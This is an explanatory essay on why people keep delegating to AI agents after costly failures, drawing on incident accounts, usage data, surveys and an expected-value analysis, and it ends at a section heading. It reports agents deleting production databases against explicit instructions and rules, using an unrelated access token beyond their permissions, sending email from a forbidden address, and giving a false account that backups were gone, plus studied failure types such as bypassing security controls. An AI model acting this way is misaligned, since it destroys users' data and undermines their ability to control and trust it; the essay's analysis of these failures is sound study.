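# Why users keep delegating to AI agents after costly failures

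## Delegation, failure and what two users did next

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, to carry out a task for someone. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent can change the file or send the email itself. Programmers use agents to write and run software, and firms use them to answer customers, run marketing campaigns and update records. Because agents act directly, their mistakes can do damage before anyone has looked at their work. Agents have wiped databases, acted against direct instructions and sent mail from addresses their users had put off limits. Many people keep using agents after such losses, and some hand over more work than they did before. Two company founders have publicly described what went wrong and why they kept using agents.

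### Lemkin and Replit

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs conferences and an online community for founders of software companies. On 11 July 2025 he began posting on X about trying to build a working app in 30 days with Replit, a coding platform whose agent writes and runs programs in response to plain-English requests. Gil follows the posts day by day in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. Lemkin found the work more addictive than any video game. By the fourth day the agent was overwriting parts of the app and filling the database with made-up people. On the eighth day it deleted the live database.

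Replit's agent deleted the database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. Lemkin had repeated that instruction many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters, according to SaaStr. The database held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then produced a false statement that it had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin knew of no way to recover the data and wrote that he would "never trust @Replit again", which TechSpot and California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* both quoted. He later recovered the data himself. How much had been at stake is debatable. The Stack thought "production", the engineers' word for a live system that real users depend on, was a rather grand term for what looked like a pet project.

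Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable on 20 July, offered a refund and announced changes, as SFist reported. Lemkin replied the same day, "Mega improvements - love it!" The main change gave each app separate development and live databases and kept the agent out of the live one by default. Replit also improved its restore function and started work on a mode that would let users discuss plans with the agent without letting it change anything. These fixes limited the damage an agent could do but did much less to stop it from acting against orders. SaaStr noted that users still could not truly enforce a code freeze.

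On 22 July Lemkin explained why he was staying with the app. He wrote that it had three main advantages "for now", and the first on his list was "I Know It". He added that he was not loyal to the company and, at that point, not even a fan. He had tried a rival the day before. Learning another tool takes time, which is a reason to stay that is unrelated to trust. In another post that day he wrote that agents were incredibly powerful but "cannot be trusted", and that anyone using them had to understand exactly what data they could access.

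In May 2025, two months before the deletion, SaaStr was using one agent, according to Tech Newsday's *SaaStr founder says human sales roles have been replaced by AI agents* (2026). By the time Lenny's Newsletter interviewed Lemkin for *We replaced our sales team with 20 AI agents*, it had 20, and he said that they and 1.2 humans did the work of a ten-person sales team. SaaStr said at its 2026 conference that it had three humans and at least 21 agents, but its page for a session at the event listed "30+" agents.

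Several of these agents are other vendors' products, but SaaStr built some of the most important on Replit. One, which the company calls 10K and describes as its vice-president of marketing, began in January 2026 as a dashboard of sales figures. SaaStr wrote that about four months later it had access to customer records and was sending campaigns autonomously. By SaaStr's figures, 10K and a second agent built on Replit together cost about $257 a month, while a mediocre marketing manager would want a salary of $140,000. All of this comes from Lemkin's own company, which was looking for podcast sponsors among agent vendors at the time, so its praise for the agents should carry less weight. The counts also come from him, but they agree on the direction and rough size of the growth.

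SaaStr's team had another agent failure on the way to that conference. In the back of an Uber, five minutes before going on stage, they had 10K prepare a mass invitation to a brunch for founders and investors. The agent asked for approval, got it, and sent the email from an address that the company's written rules had prohibited for years. The team could not recall the messages. SaaStr wrote that this would have bothered the team deeply a year earlier, but "The agent is forgiven" because a human marketing manager would make exactly the same mistake.

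### Crane and PocketOS

Jeremy Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an agent from Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

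After running into a credential mismatch, the agent looked for an access token, a string of characters that lets a program identify itself to an online service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains. He did not know that it also gave full authority over PocketOS's account at Railway, the firm that hosted its data. The agent used the token to send Railway one command, which deleted the storage volume holding the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's rules both prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions that nobody had requested.

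The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to pick up cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he still did not know whether Railway could recover the rest. On Sunday he reached Railway's chief executive, whose team restored the data within half an hour. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that Railway kept separate disaster backups off site. Railway then changed its system so that deletions ordered by a program can be reversed for 48 hours, as deletions made in its web dashboard already could.

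Two days later Crane told ABC News he was still "extremely bullish on AI" (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). "I still will absolutely use it every day for everything we're doing," he said, and he thought it would be stupid not to. He also said people did not fully understand the risks, "because I thought we were protected."

Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the way Railway stored backups. The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, blamed PocketOS for switching off the prompts that make a person approve each action. That criticism may not fit the facts well, because those prompts guard Railway's official connector for agents, and this agent bypassed the connector with a raw command. The site's stronger point is that the danger was already known, since Crane himself had listed earlier cases of Cursor agents destroying people's work.

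### What they delegated and what failed

Delegation means giving an agent the authority to carry out a task, including discretion over how to do it. Crane delegated a routine job in a test environment. He never authorized the agent to delete anything, but a token in a file let it do so, so authority alone doesn't describe his position. Autonomy is how much an agent does, and with what permissions, before a person approves or checks its work. It depends on the permissions the agent actually has, whatever its user intended, so PocketOS's agent had far more autonomy than Crane believed he had given it.

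An agent's action is a costly failure if it causes a loss of data, money, time, confidentiality or reputation that its user notices and minds. Both deletions qualify, even though both men got their data back. Crane lost days, and when he wrote his account he expected to spend weeks straightening out his billing records. SaaStr's brunch email broke an explicit rule and nobody could undo it, but the team decided not to mind, so it probably doesn't qualify. By SaaStr's own account, it would have qualified a year earlier. A firm can therefore have fewer costly failures because its people have stopped minding, even if its agents haven't improved.

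### Reliance without trust

Reliance is handing a task to the agent and acting on the result, while trust is the belief or feeling that the agent will do what the person wants under uncertainty. People use the two words interchangeably in everyday speech, which makes Lemkin seem to contradict himself, since he swore off Replit and went back to it within a few days. Gil was more exact in saying that Lemkin would continue to use the assistant despite having lost some trust in Replit.

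That makes sense because he knew the app, and the separate databases meant that a repeat of the same failure would do less damage. He therefore needed less trust to hand over the same work. He still let the agent write code, but he no longer took its reports at face value. He had nearly lost the data because of its false statement about recovery, and he told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the statement and found out that it was wrong.

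It also matters whom or what the user stopped trusting. Lemkin distinguished the company, which he no longer liked, from the app, which he still found useful. Crane was disappointed largely with safeguards, meaning anything that makes a failure rarer or less damaging. He had assumed that a token for managing domains could only manage domains, and that a backup would survive the loss of the original. Someone who blames the token can replace it and delegate again without contradicting themselves. It is less clear whether Crane blamed the right thing, because the agent searched for a token and sent the command, against two sets of rules.

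### What "kept using it" can mean

Both founders kept using agents, but people do this in three different ways after a failure. Some carry on exactly as before. Others give the agent the same work under tighter limits, such as an access token with fewer permissions or a rule that a person must approve every deletion. Still others expand their use, with more tasks, more permissions or fewer checks.

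Lemkin delegated more to agents while also tightening some limits on them. Replit's agent could no longer reach a live database by default, but SaaStr went from one agent to about twenty, and one of them gained access to customer records and the ability to email thousands of people. In 2025 SaaStr had advised companies to start agents on minimal permissions, expand those permissions as the agents proved reliable, and keep traditional development practices for business-critical systems until the industry matured. In 2026 it advised them to review every output for the first 30 days and keep human approval for irreversible actions. This change could be a gradual expansion that went to plan, or a sign that caution was wearing off. The second reading is hard to dismiss because a person approved the brunch email in a hurry from a moving car.

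Crane is harder to classify. "Every day for everything" suggests he planned to use agents as widely as before, or more widely. But he said it in an interview four days after the deletion, while also demanding that vendors limit each token to its purpose and require a confirmation that no agent could complete by itself. He was stating an intention, and we can't infer from it what permissions his agents had a month later.

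Even with tighter limits on each task, a user can run more risk in total by delegating more tasks. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent does 10 tasks a week and one task in 500 ends in a costly failure. A new safeguard cuts that rate to one in 1,000, and the reassured user starts delegating 50 tasks a week. Expected failures rise from 0.02 to 0.05 a week, or from about one a year to between two and three.

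### Sound judgement, error or collective problem

Crane may be right to keep using agents. If they save enough work, they are worth using despite an occasional disaster, and giving them up after one bad weekend would be a mistake.

He may also be erring in a predictable direction, as many people in his place would. Months of smooth work can make disasters seem rarer than they are. A quick apology and a fix may restore more confidence than the fix justifies. People get used to breaches of their own rules, and a new backup can tempt them to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

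Users may also continue without reasoning badly. Each may correctly decide that the gains from delegating outweigh the losses, yet the overall result can still be bad, because some losses fall on other people or a shared cause makes many users' agents fail together. The rental firms had not chosen to put an agent near their reservations, but they had to deal with the customers at the counter on Saturday morning.

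Two cases cannot show which of these is common, or that most users stay. Both men run companies and had large audiences; Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. Both also got their data back, which must have made it easier to carry on. Users who lose a folder of files and quietly cancel their subscription don't make the news, and neither do those who shrug and start the next task. New incidents keep appearing. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a case in which the professor also lost a year of lecture notes. But a list of accidents leaves out all the tasks that went well and doesn't show how many of the owners came back. Measuring that would require usage records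 from a great many people, including those who left.

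## What usage data and surveys show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, some of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Users can turn these prompts off, which Anthropic calls full auto-approve. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions.

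Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work from the agent's start to its stop. If people had just stopped paying attention, interruptions should have fallen.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves every step has already reviewed it, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work, monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. The experienced user's approach is sensible for programming because a programmer can test code and compare versions before releasing anything.

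These figures have other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic lists. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The default setting pushes beginners towards approving each step, so part of the rise may come from people changing the settings to suit their preferences. Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help.

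A user who must approve each action can prevent a harmful one, but interrupting only stops an action that has already started. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so watching the screen would hardly have helped. Interrupting, the experienced user's method, is plainly worse for deletions, though it may be just as safe for slow, reversible work.

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate comes from 998,481 tool calls, or single actions, by agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude, and it excludes Claude Code. Claude classified the actions from their context. About 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none, so Anthropic treated the figures for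 human involvement as upper limits.

The 0.8% is a share of actions, and because one task can take many actions, the share of tasks that include an irreversible one can be much higher. If a task takes 100 actions and irreversible ones occur at random, the chance that it includes at least one is 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. The actual share of tasks is probably lower, because irreversible actions cluster in certain kinds of work, such as sending messages. Most irreversible actions are also harmless, since most emails to customers are supposed to go out.

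Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But none of these figures separate users who had suffered a loss from users who had not. They show what people do as they gain experience, which usually includes some failures, so we can't tell from them how a failure affects users' behavior.

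### Failures experienced and failures imagined

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked users directly about failures. They first collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums and found 4,367 that described an agent departing from what its user expected. They sorted these failures into 23 types, such as ignoring an instruction, continuing without making progress and bypassing a security control. In July and August 2026, they asked 73 experienced users to rate five types each, using a short scenario for each type, and collected 365 sets of ratings.

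Participants first said whether they had experienced that type of failure. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how serious it was, how easy it was to notice and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks afterwards. Participants had experienced the failure in 187 cases. In another 114 they hadn't but could imagine it happening, and in 64 they thought it would not happen in their work.

People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than people who could only imagine it, and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. The gaps were wider when the comparison was with people who thought the failure implausible. The statistical model accounted for some raters being harsher than others and some types of failure being worse than others. Mittal and colleagues connect the result to the description-experience gap, the finding that people give rare events less weight when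 they learn the odds from experience than when they are told the odds.

Experienced participants may have become less worried, or their failures may just have been milder. They rated their own most recent case, while the others rated a hypothetical one, and the two may have differed a lot in severity. In one of the scenarios, an agent departs from an agreed plan and wipes every record in a live database, but a participant who reported that type of failure may have lost only ten minutes. The model accounted for the type of failure but couldn't correct for differences in severity within a type.

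The participants' memories of failures were also incomplete. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 types. After they saw the scenarios, every type was recognized by at least one person. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A survey that only asks users whether an agent has ever failed them will therefore miss many failures.

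#### The worst failures

Participants tended to expect the types of failure they considered more serious to be harder to notice. Across the 23 types, the rank correlation between perceived seriousness and expected ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. If participants are right, the most serious failures are also the least likely to change anyone's behavior, so total risk can grow unnoticed.

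Security circumvention, in which an agent bypasses or disables a control to continue its task, had the highest average severity (4.24), followed by exposure of private information (4.14). Security circumvention also deterred people most, with an average willingness to delegate again of 2.14, close to "slightly unlikely" and 0.90 points below the other types. But only five of the 17 people who rated it had experienced it. People who only imagine a failure tend to report being more put off, so the 2.14 average may overstate how many would stop.

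#### What users changed

Mittal and colleagues also asked people what they did after the failure. Among those who had experienced it, the most common longer-term change was to the agent's instructions, at 36% of the changes they described. People tended to change an agent's permissions when it had overstepped its authority, and to check its output by hand when it had given a false account of its work. One participant, who had relied on the agent's summaries, started reading every code change before accepting it. Another stopped letting the agent write code until they had agreed on the scope, and limited its time and attempts.

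Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose restricting permissions. Those who had experienced one tended to propose better instructions and more checking, which the researchers considered more pragmatic. Rewriting an instruction is easier than rebuilding a system of permissions, but it gives weaker protection. Ignoring an explicit instruction was the second most common failure in the Reddit posts, at 13%, and the agents that deleted Lemkin's and Crane's databases both had instructions against doing so. The survey asked about changes that people had made "or would make", so some answers are only intentions.

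### Gains that outweigh errors

Users may stay because even a bad failure is small next to everything else they have gained. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this attitude among 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* uses "agency" to mean a person's ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. The researchers, most of them at Google or the research firm Gemic, collected video diaries and held two-hour interviews in people's homes and offices between April and July 2025. Few people had AI agents then, and the participants mainly used chatbots, most often ChatGPT.

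One participant, a business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, but then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to build the presentation herself. She never considered giving up the chatbot. She believed it had helped her recognize spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and the failure mattered little to her by comparison.

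Sal, a medical student, got investment advice based on a made-up figure. He laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Like Lemkin, he kept relying on a system he didn't trust. Teddy, a salesman, said the risk was worth it if the chance of an error was small and the damage fairly low.

Teddy's second condition is much easier to meet with a chatbot. Rhonda could see that her chatbot had produced nothing, and she still had ten hours. Sal could decide what to do about the error on his screen, but an agent with access to his brokerage account could have traded on the figure first. The study therefore supports the idea that people weigh errors against gains, but it doesn't show whether they would find the gains worth the errors when the system acts by itself.

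Beacock and colleagues are also cautious about the gains, some of which may be illusory. A few participants felt no increase in agency, including a man who used AI often but only to look things up. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately recruited keen adopters. Interviews also can't show that the gains caused people to keep using AI, since someone with a settled habit may well overstate its benefits when asked.

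### Trust and use among developers

Programmers have had agents longer than most people. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for developers, surveys them every year, and its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses. Of the respondents who use coding assistants or agents, 73% use them daily, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

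Most respondents trusted AI output only under certain conditions. Of the 14,304 people who answered the question on trust, 48% trusted it when they could easily verify it, 16% for low-risk work only, and 16% for many tasks but not for important decisions. Only 7% trusted it for important decisions, and 12% did not trust it for most work. Stack Overflow added up the first four groups and reported that 87% had some level of trust, up from 31% the year before. That count is generous, since four in five respondents attached a condition.

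Most respondents also kept AI away from the riskiest work. About two-thirds of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems. People can use AI every day and still have limited trust in it if they delegate work they can check. The 20% figure may be too low, though, because people can report only the access they know their AI has. Crane, for example, had given his agent a job in a test environment, so he presumably would not have reported using AI on a live system.

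Agent use is growing quickly. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* reports that 59% of respondents to a shorter survey in 2026 used agents, almost double the share in the company's 2025 annual survey. According to a copy of the results on traeai, 37% used agents daily at work in April 2026, up from 14%. The share using no AI tools also rose, from 14% to 21%.

These comparisons are shaky. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow promotes its annual survey mainly through its own site, blog and email list, so the respondents are volunteers rather than a random sample. The survey's question about AI use also changed in 2026. The rise in respondents using no AI could mean that some developers gave up on it, or just that different people answered.

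### Firms that cut back

Most figures on firms come from surveys commissioned by companies that sell software or advice to the kind of firm surveyed. These companies gain if their customers believe that agents are both unavoidable and hard to control.

The accounting and consulting firm EY found that 99% of organizations using agents reported incidents or near misses, according to International Business Times' *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (2026). Fewer than half of the chief executives said they could shut an agent down immediately. Dataiku, which sells AI software, commissioned a poll of 685 chief information officers in eight countries. It found that 31% of them, and 53% of those in the UK, had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, according to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went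 rogue* (2026). Much of the gap between 99% and 31% is probably due to EY's inclusion of near misses. Dataiku's figure is closer to a count of costly failures.

In September 2026, IBM surveyed 3,221 executives at large employers in Europe and the Gulf, and four in five said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the previous year. Of those, 40% said they had changed their AI policy in response, as Nordqvist reported in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (2026). The other 60% may still have acted without rewriting their policy, for example by replacing a faulty token or withdrawing an agent. The survey covered AI incidents in general, including those that didn't involve agents.

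The clearest evidence of firms pulling back comes from a survey of more than 2,500 senior decision-makers commissioned by Sinch, which sells customer messaging services. About three-quarters had shut down or rolled back a customer-facing agent after launching it, Customer Experience Dive reported. Nearly a third named exposure of customer data as the leading cause, and 22% named false output or risk to the brand. Another 16% could not work out what went wrong. Among firms with mature rules for managing AI, 81% had shut down or rolled back an agent. Perhaps those firms catch more failures, or have a procedure for withdrawing an agent and are willing to use it.

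But few of these firms were giving up on agents. In the same survey, 88% expected to have agents in full production within the next year, according to ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*. If both figures cover all the respondents, at least 62% of firms (74 + 88 − 100) had pulled an agent and still expected to have agents in full production. BriefGlance's *74% of Enterprises Roll Back AI Customer Agents Due to Governance Failures* adds that 98% were increasing their spending on AI.

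Some firms have become more cautious about autonomy while keeping their agents. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked firms with autonomous agents whether they let the agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year. The share answering yes to either fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August, as Plumb reported in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (2026). A month is a short time for so many firms to change their minds, and a different mix of respondents could account for some of the drop. The figures also combine current practice with plans.

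Other firms had set limits from the start. In a Harvard Business Review survey that Fortune (2025) covered, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks and 39% kept them to supervised or less important work. Ten percent had looked into agents and decided against them.

### The people who left

All this evidence has the same weakness to some degree. People who quit after a failure drop out of any sample of current users, so those who remain look more forgiving than the full group who experienced a failure. Suppose 100 people suffer a serious loss and 40 give up agents. If a researcher later surveys the remaining 60 and finds that 54 are happy to delegate again, the survey result is 90%, even though those 54 are only 54% of the people who had the loss.

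Mittal and colleagues recruited people who often delegate to agents, because they needed participants who could judge the failures. On average, participants rated their frequency of use at 4.73 out of 5. Recruiting frequent users is a sound way to study types of failure, but it excludes people who gave up agents after a failure such as losing a database, so the sample is tilted towards people willing to carry on.

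Departures could even produce the rise in Anthropic's auto-approve rate without anyone changing their habits. Among 100 new users, 20 might always use auto-approve and 80 might never use it. If all 20 stay until their 750th session but only 30 of the others do, the rate doubles from 20% to 40% (20 of the remaining 50). Real users surely do change their settings, so departures are unlikely to explain the whole rise. But those who reached 750 sessions were an unusual group. The chart covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so users who got that far must have averaged about five sessions a day.

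In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 49% of daily AI users trusted it, compared with 30% of weekly users (Stack Overflow, 2026). Using AI may build trust, or people who distrust it may use it less. Both are probably true, but a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two effects.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. People post on Reddit when something unusual or infuriating has happened, so disasters are far more common in the posts than in ordinary work. A programmer whose employer requires an agent will also look like a loyal user, however badly the last failure went.

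### Following the same users

To find out how a costly failure affects users, researchers would have to follow the same people from before the loss until well after it. They would record how many tasks each person delegated, which permissions the agent had, and how often the person approved, interrupted or checked its work. They would also need to ask about trust separately, at regular intervals. Anyone who stopped using the agent would stay in the study, with their delegation counted as zero.

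The researchers would also need a comparison group, because almost everyone is delegating more. Suppose users who lost data went from 20 tasks a week to 24, while similar users without a loss went from 20 to 32 over the same months. Although the first group delegated more than before, the loss would have reduced their delegation by eight tasks a week: (24 − 20) − (32 − 20) = −8. Similarly, Lemkin went from one agent to about twenty, but we don't know how many he would have had if Replit's agent had not deleted his database.

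People who give agents more freedom are more likely to suffer a loss and may also be quicker to forgive one. Researchers comparing users who suffered a loss with users who didn't would therefore have to match them on how much autonomy they allowed beforehand. It would be better still to compare users whose agents made the same mistake, only some of whom, by chance, recovered their data. Researchers can't ethically delete people's databases at random, but real accidents already allow some comparisons of this kind.

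The study would have to be large. If one user in 1,000 had a costly failure each month, a panel of 1,000 people would produce about six cases in half a year, while a vendor with a million users would see about 6,000. Anthropic can already link a user's Claude Code sessions over time, but it can't reliably do this for agents that other companies build on its models. A vendor's records would still omit a lot, including how much a deleted file mattered to its owner. Researchers would also have to contact people who cancelled, because a closed account doesn't show whether its owner gave up on agents or moved to a competitor.

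## When another delegation is worth its expected cost

Crane told ABC News that it would be stupid to stop using agents, and he may have been right. Whether to delegate the next task depends on what the agent will probably save or cost from now on. Even someone who has just lost a database can estimate that with four numbers.

### The value of one more task

Let B be the benefit of giving a task to an agent instead of using the best alternative, which might be doing the work oneself, hiring someone or using a different tool. Let m be the cost of supervision, meaning the time that goes into writing instructions, approving actions and checking results. The chance that the task ends in a costly failure is p, and the size of the loss is L. On average, failures then cost p times L per task, so the net value of delegating is:

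B − m − pL

Suppose an agent saves $40 worth of work on each task and needs $5 worth of supervision, and one task in 2,000 ends in a failure that costs $20,000. The expected loss from failure is $10 a task, so delegating a task is worth $40 − $5 − $10 = $25 on average. Over 2,000 tasks, the user should expect to gain $70,000 after paying for supervision, lose $20,000 to one failure, and come out $50,000 ahead.

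Few users know p, but they can work out how high it would have to be before delegating stopped paying. Setting the net value to zero and solving for p gives the break-even failure probability:

p* = (B − m)/L

In the example, p* is 35/20,000, or 1 in 571, so the agent would still be worth using if the true failure rate were three times the user's estimate of 1 in 2,000. But if a failure cost $200,000, p* would be about 1 in 5,700, and the user would lose an average of $65 a task.

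This expected-value case for continuing to delegate assumes that the agent saves as much as the user thinks, that the estimates of p and L are roughly right, that the user can survive the loss, and that the user is the one who bears it.

### The loss that has already happened

Now suppose the $20,000 failure happened yesterday. If the user delegates the next task, they can expect to be $19,975 down in total, compared with $20,000 if they don't. The difference is still $25, because the past loss is the same either way. The failure can change the answer only by giving the user reason to revise p or L.

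The sunk-cost error is letting unrecoverable money or effort influence a decision. The usual case is a firm that keeps a poor agent because it spent six months building around it. A user who quits in anger over the $20,000 loss, while still believing that each new task is worth $25, makes the same error in the opposite direction. Someone who keeps delegating to win the money back also makes the error. Recovering the loss would take 800 tasks, but whether each task is worth delegating doesn't depend on the loss.

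A switching cost is different because it still lies ahead. Lemkin's first reason for staying with his Replit app was that he knew it. He couldn't recover the hours he had spent learning Replit, but he could avoid spending more on learning a rival. If moving would take $2,000 worth of time and the rival would be worth $4 more per task, the move would break even after 500 tasks, so only someone planning more tasks than that should switch. People may also stay out of status quo bias, which Xiao, Piara and colleagues, in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, describe as a general preference for sticking with a previously chosen option. The two look the same from the outside, but a user with a real switching cost should be able to estimate it roughly.

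People also learn from failures, but a lesson is a reason to stay with an agent only if it would be less useful with another. Crane learned that a token he had made for managing domains could delete his data. That knowledge should lower his future losses with any vendor's agent, so it gives him no reason to prefer Cursor. Knowing how a particular agent misreports its work is much less useful with other agents, so a user can fairly count giving up that advantage against switching. The loss from the original failure is a sunk cost in either case.

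#### Escalation of commitment

An agent's failure might also lead people to use agents more if they were the ones who chose that agent. In Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), business students played an executive dividing research money between parts of a company. Some had picked a division to fund in an earlier round, while others inherited someone else's choice. When the division did badly, those who had picked it gave it more money than those who had inherited it. Putting more into a failing course of action when one is personally responsible for it became known as escalation of commitment.

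Later attempts to replicate the result have been less successful. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one mixed result and one failure. The failure, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), found no escalation among 365 participants. They invested more in the more promising projects, which is roughly what maximizing expected value requires. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which followed a plan registered in advance, found partial support for Staw.

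The effect may be real in some settings, but it is too unreliable to explain much of why people keep delegating. It also applies only when the course of action is failing. An agent that gains its user $50,000 for every 2,000 tasks isn't failing, even if one of those tasks was a disaster. A better test would be whether managers who chose an agent themselves expand its use after a loss more than managers who inherited it.

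### The alternative fails too

Since B is the benefit over the best alternative, it should account for the alternative's own accidents. If the alternative is a contractor who would cause a $20,000 loss once in 4,000 tasks, the contractor's expected loss is $5 a task. If the user's $40 estimate of B left this out, B is really $45 and the net value rises to $30. If the contractor had accidents as often as the agent, the two expected losses would cancel and the net value would be the full $35.

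SaaStr forgave its agent for the brunch email on the grounds that a human marketing manager would have made the same mistake. That comparison is incomplete because SaaStr didn't say how often either would make it, and a human could make it a tenth as often.

Good figures for such comparisons are scarce. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six current models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. That mostly concerns B, because somebody has to finish or correct substandard work. An agent that falls short of an employee can still be worth using because it costs so much less. The result doesn't show whether the employee or the agent is more likely to wipe a database.

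After a failure, the best alternative is often another agent. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) suggests how much that choice can matter. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the agent that deleted PocketOS's data. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Even if working with Opus 4.6 is better than working alone, a user might therefore do better by switching agents. The pilot measured speed, so it doesn't show which model has more accidents.

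### How much agents really save

Most users judge B by how much time they feel they save, and that feeling can be badly wrong. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on their own projects, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected a saving, and their forecast was off by 43 percentage points, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

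AI tools have improved a lot since then. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% among the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% among the new ones, but both estimates are imprecise enough to be compatible with no saving. METR thinks the true savings were larger, because the developers who expected most from AI tended to refuse to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

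The second trial is therefore a poor measure of how much agents save today. METR's November 2026 pilot is newer, but everyone in it had an AI model, so it can't measure those savings.

Workers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and found that the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. For the value of their work, the median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value differ because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might spend an hour using it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but if the project hardly needs one, the dashboard is worth less than days of work.

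Even the value figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew about the first trial.

These estimates lead to very different decisions. Suppose a task would take an hour without AI, the person's time is worth $60 an hour, and the expected loss is still $10. Suppose also that the time with AI includes supervision, so there is no separate m to subtract.

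| Estimate of the gain | Saved per task | Net value after expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as fast (METR survey, median) | $40.00 | $30.00 |
| 1.4 times the value (METR survey, lowest median) | $17.14 | $7.14 |
| 18% less time (METR trial, returning developers) | $10.80 | $0.80 |
| 4% less time (METR trial, new developers) | $2.40 | −$7.60 |

The agent is equally dangerous in every row. For a user deciding whether to stay after a failure, an honest estimate of B could matter as much as the failure itself.

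People sometimes underestimate how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier trial described in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap*, freelancers using GitHub Copilot finished a small, self-contained programming task 56% faster but estimated the gain at about 35%. Across the research as a whole, however, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, 2026) found positive effects on programmers' productivity more often in people's perceptions than in objective measurements.

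#### Experience may not correct the error

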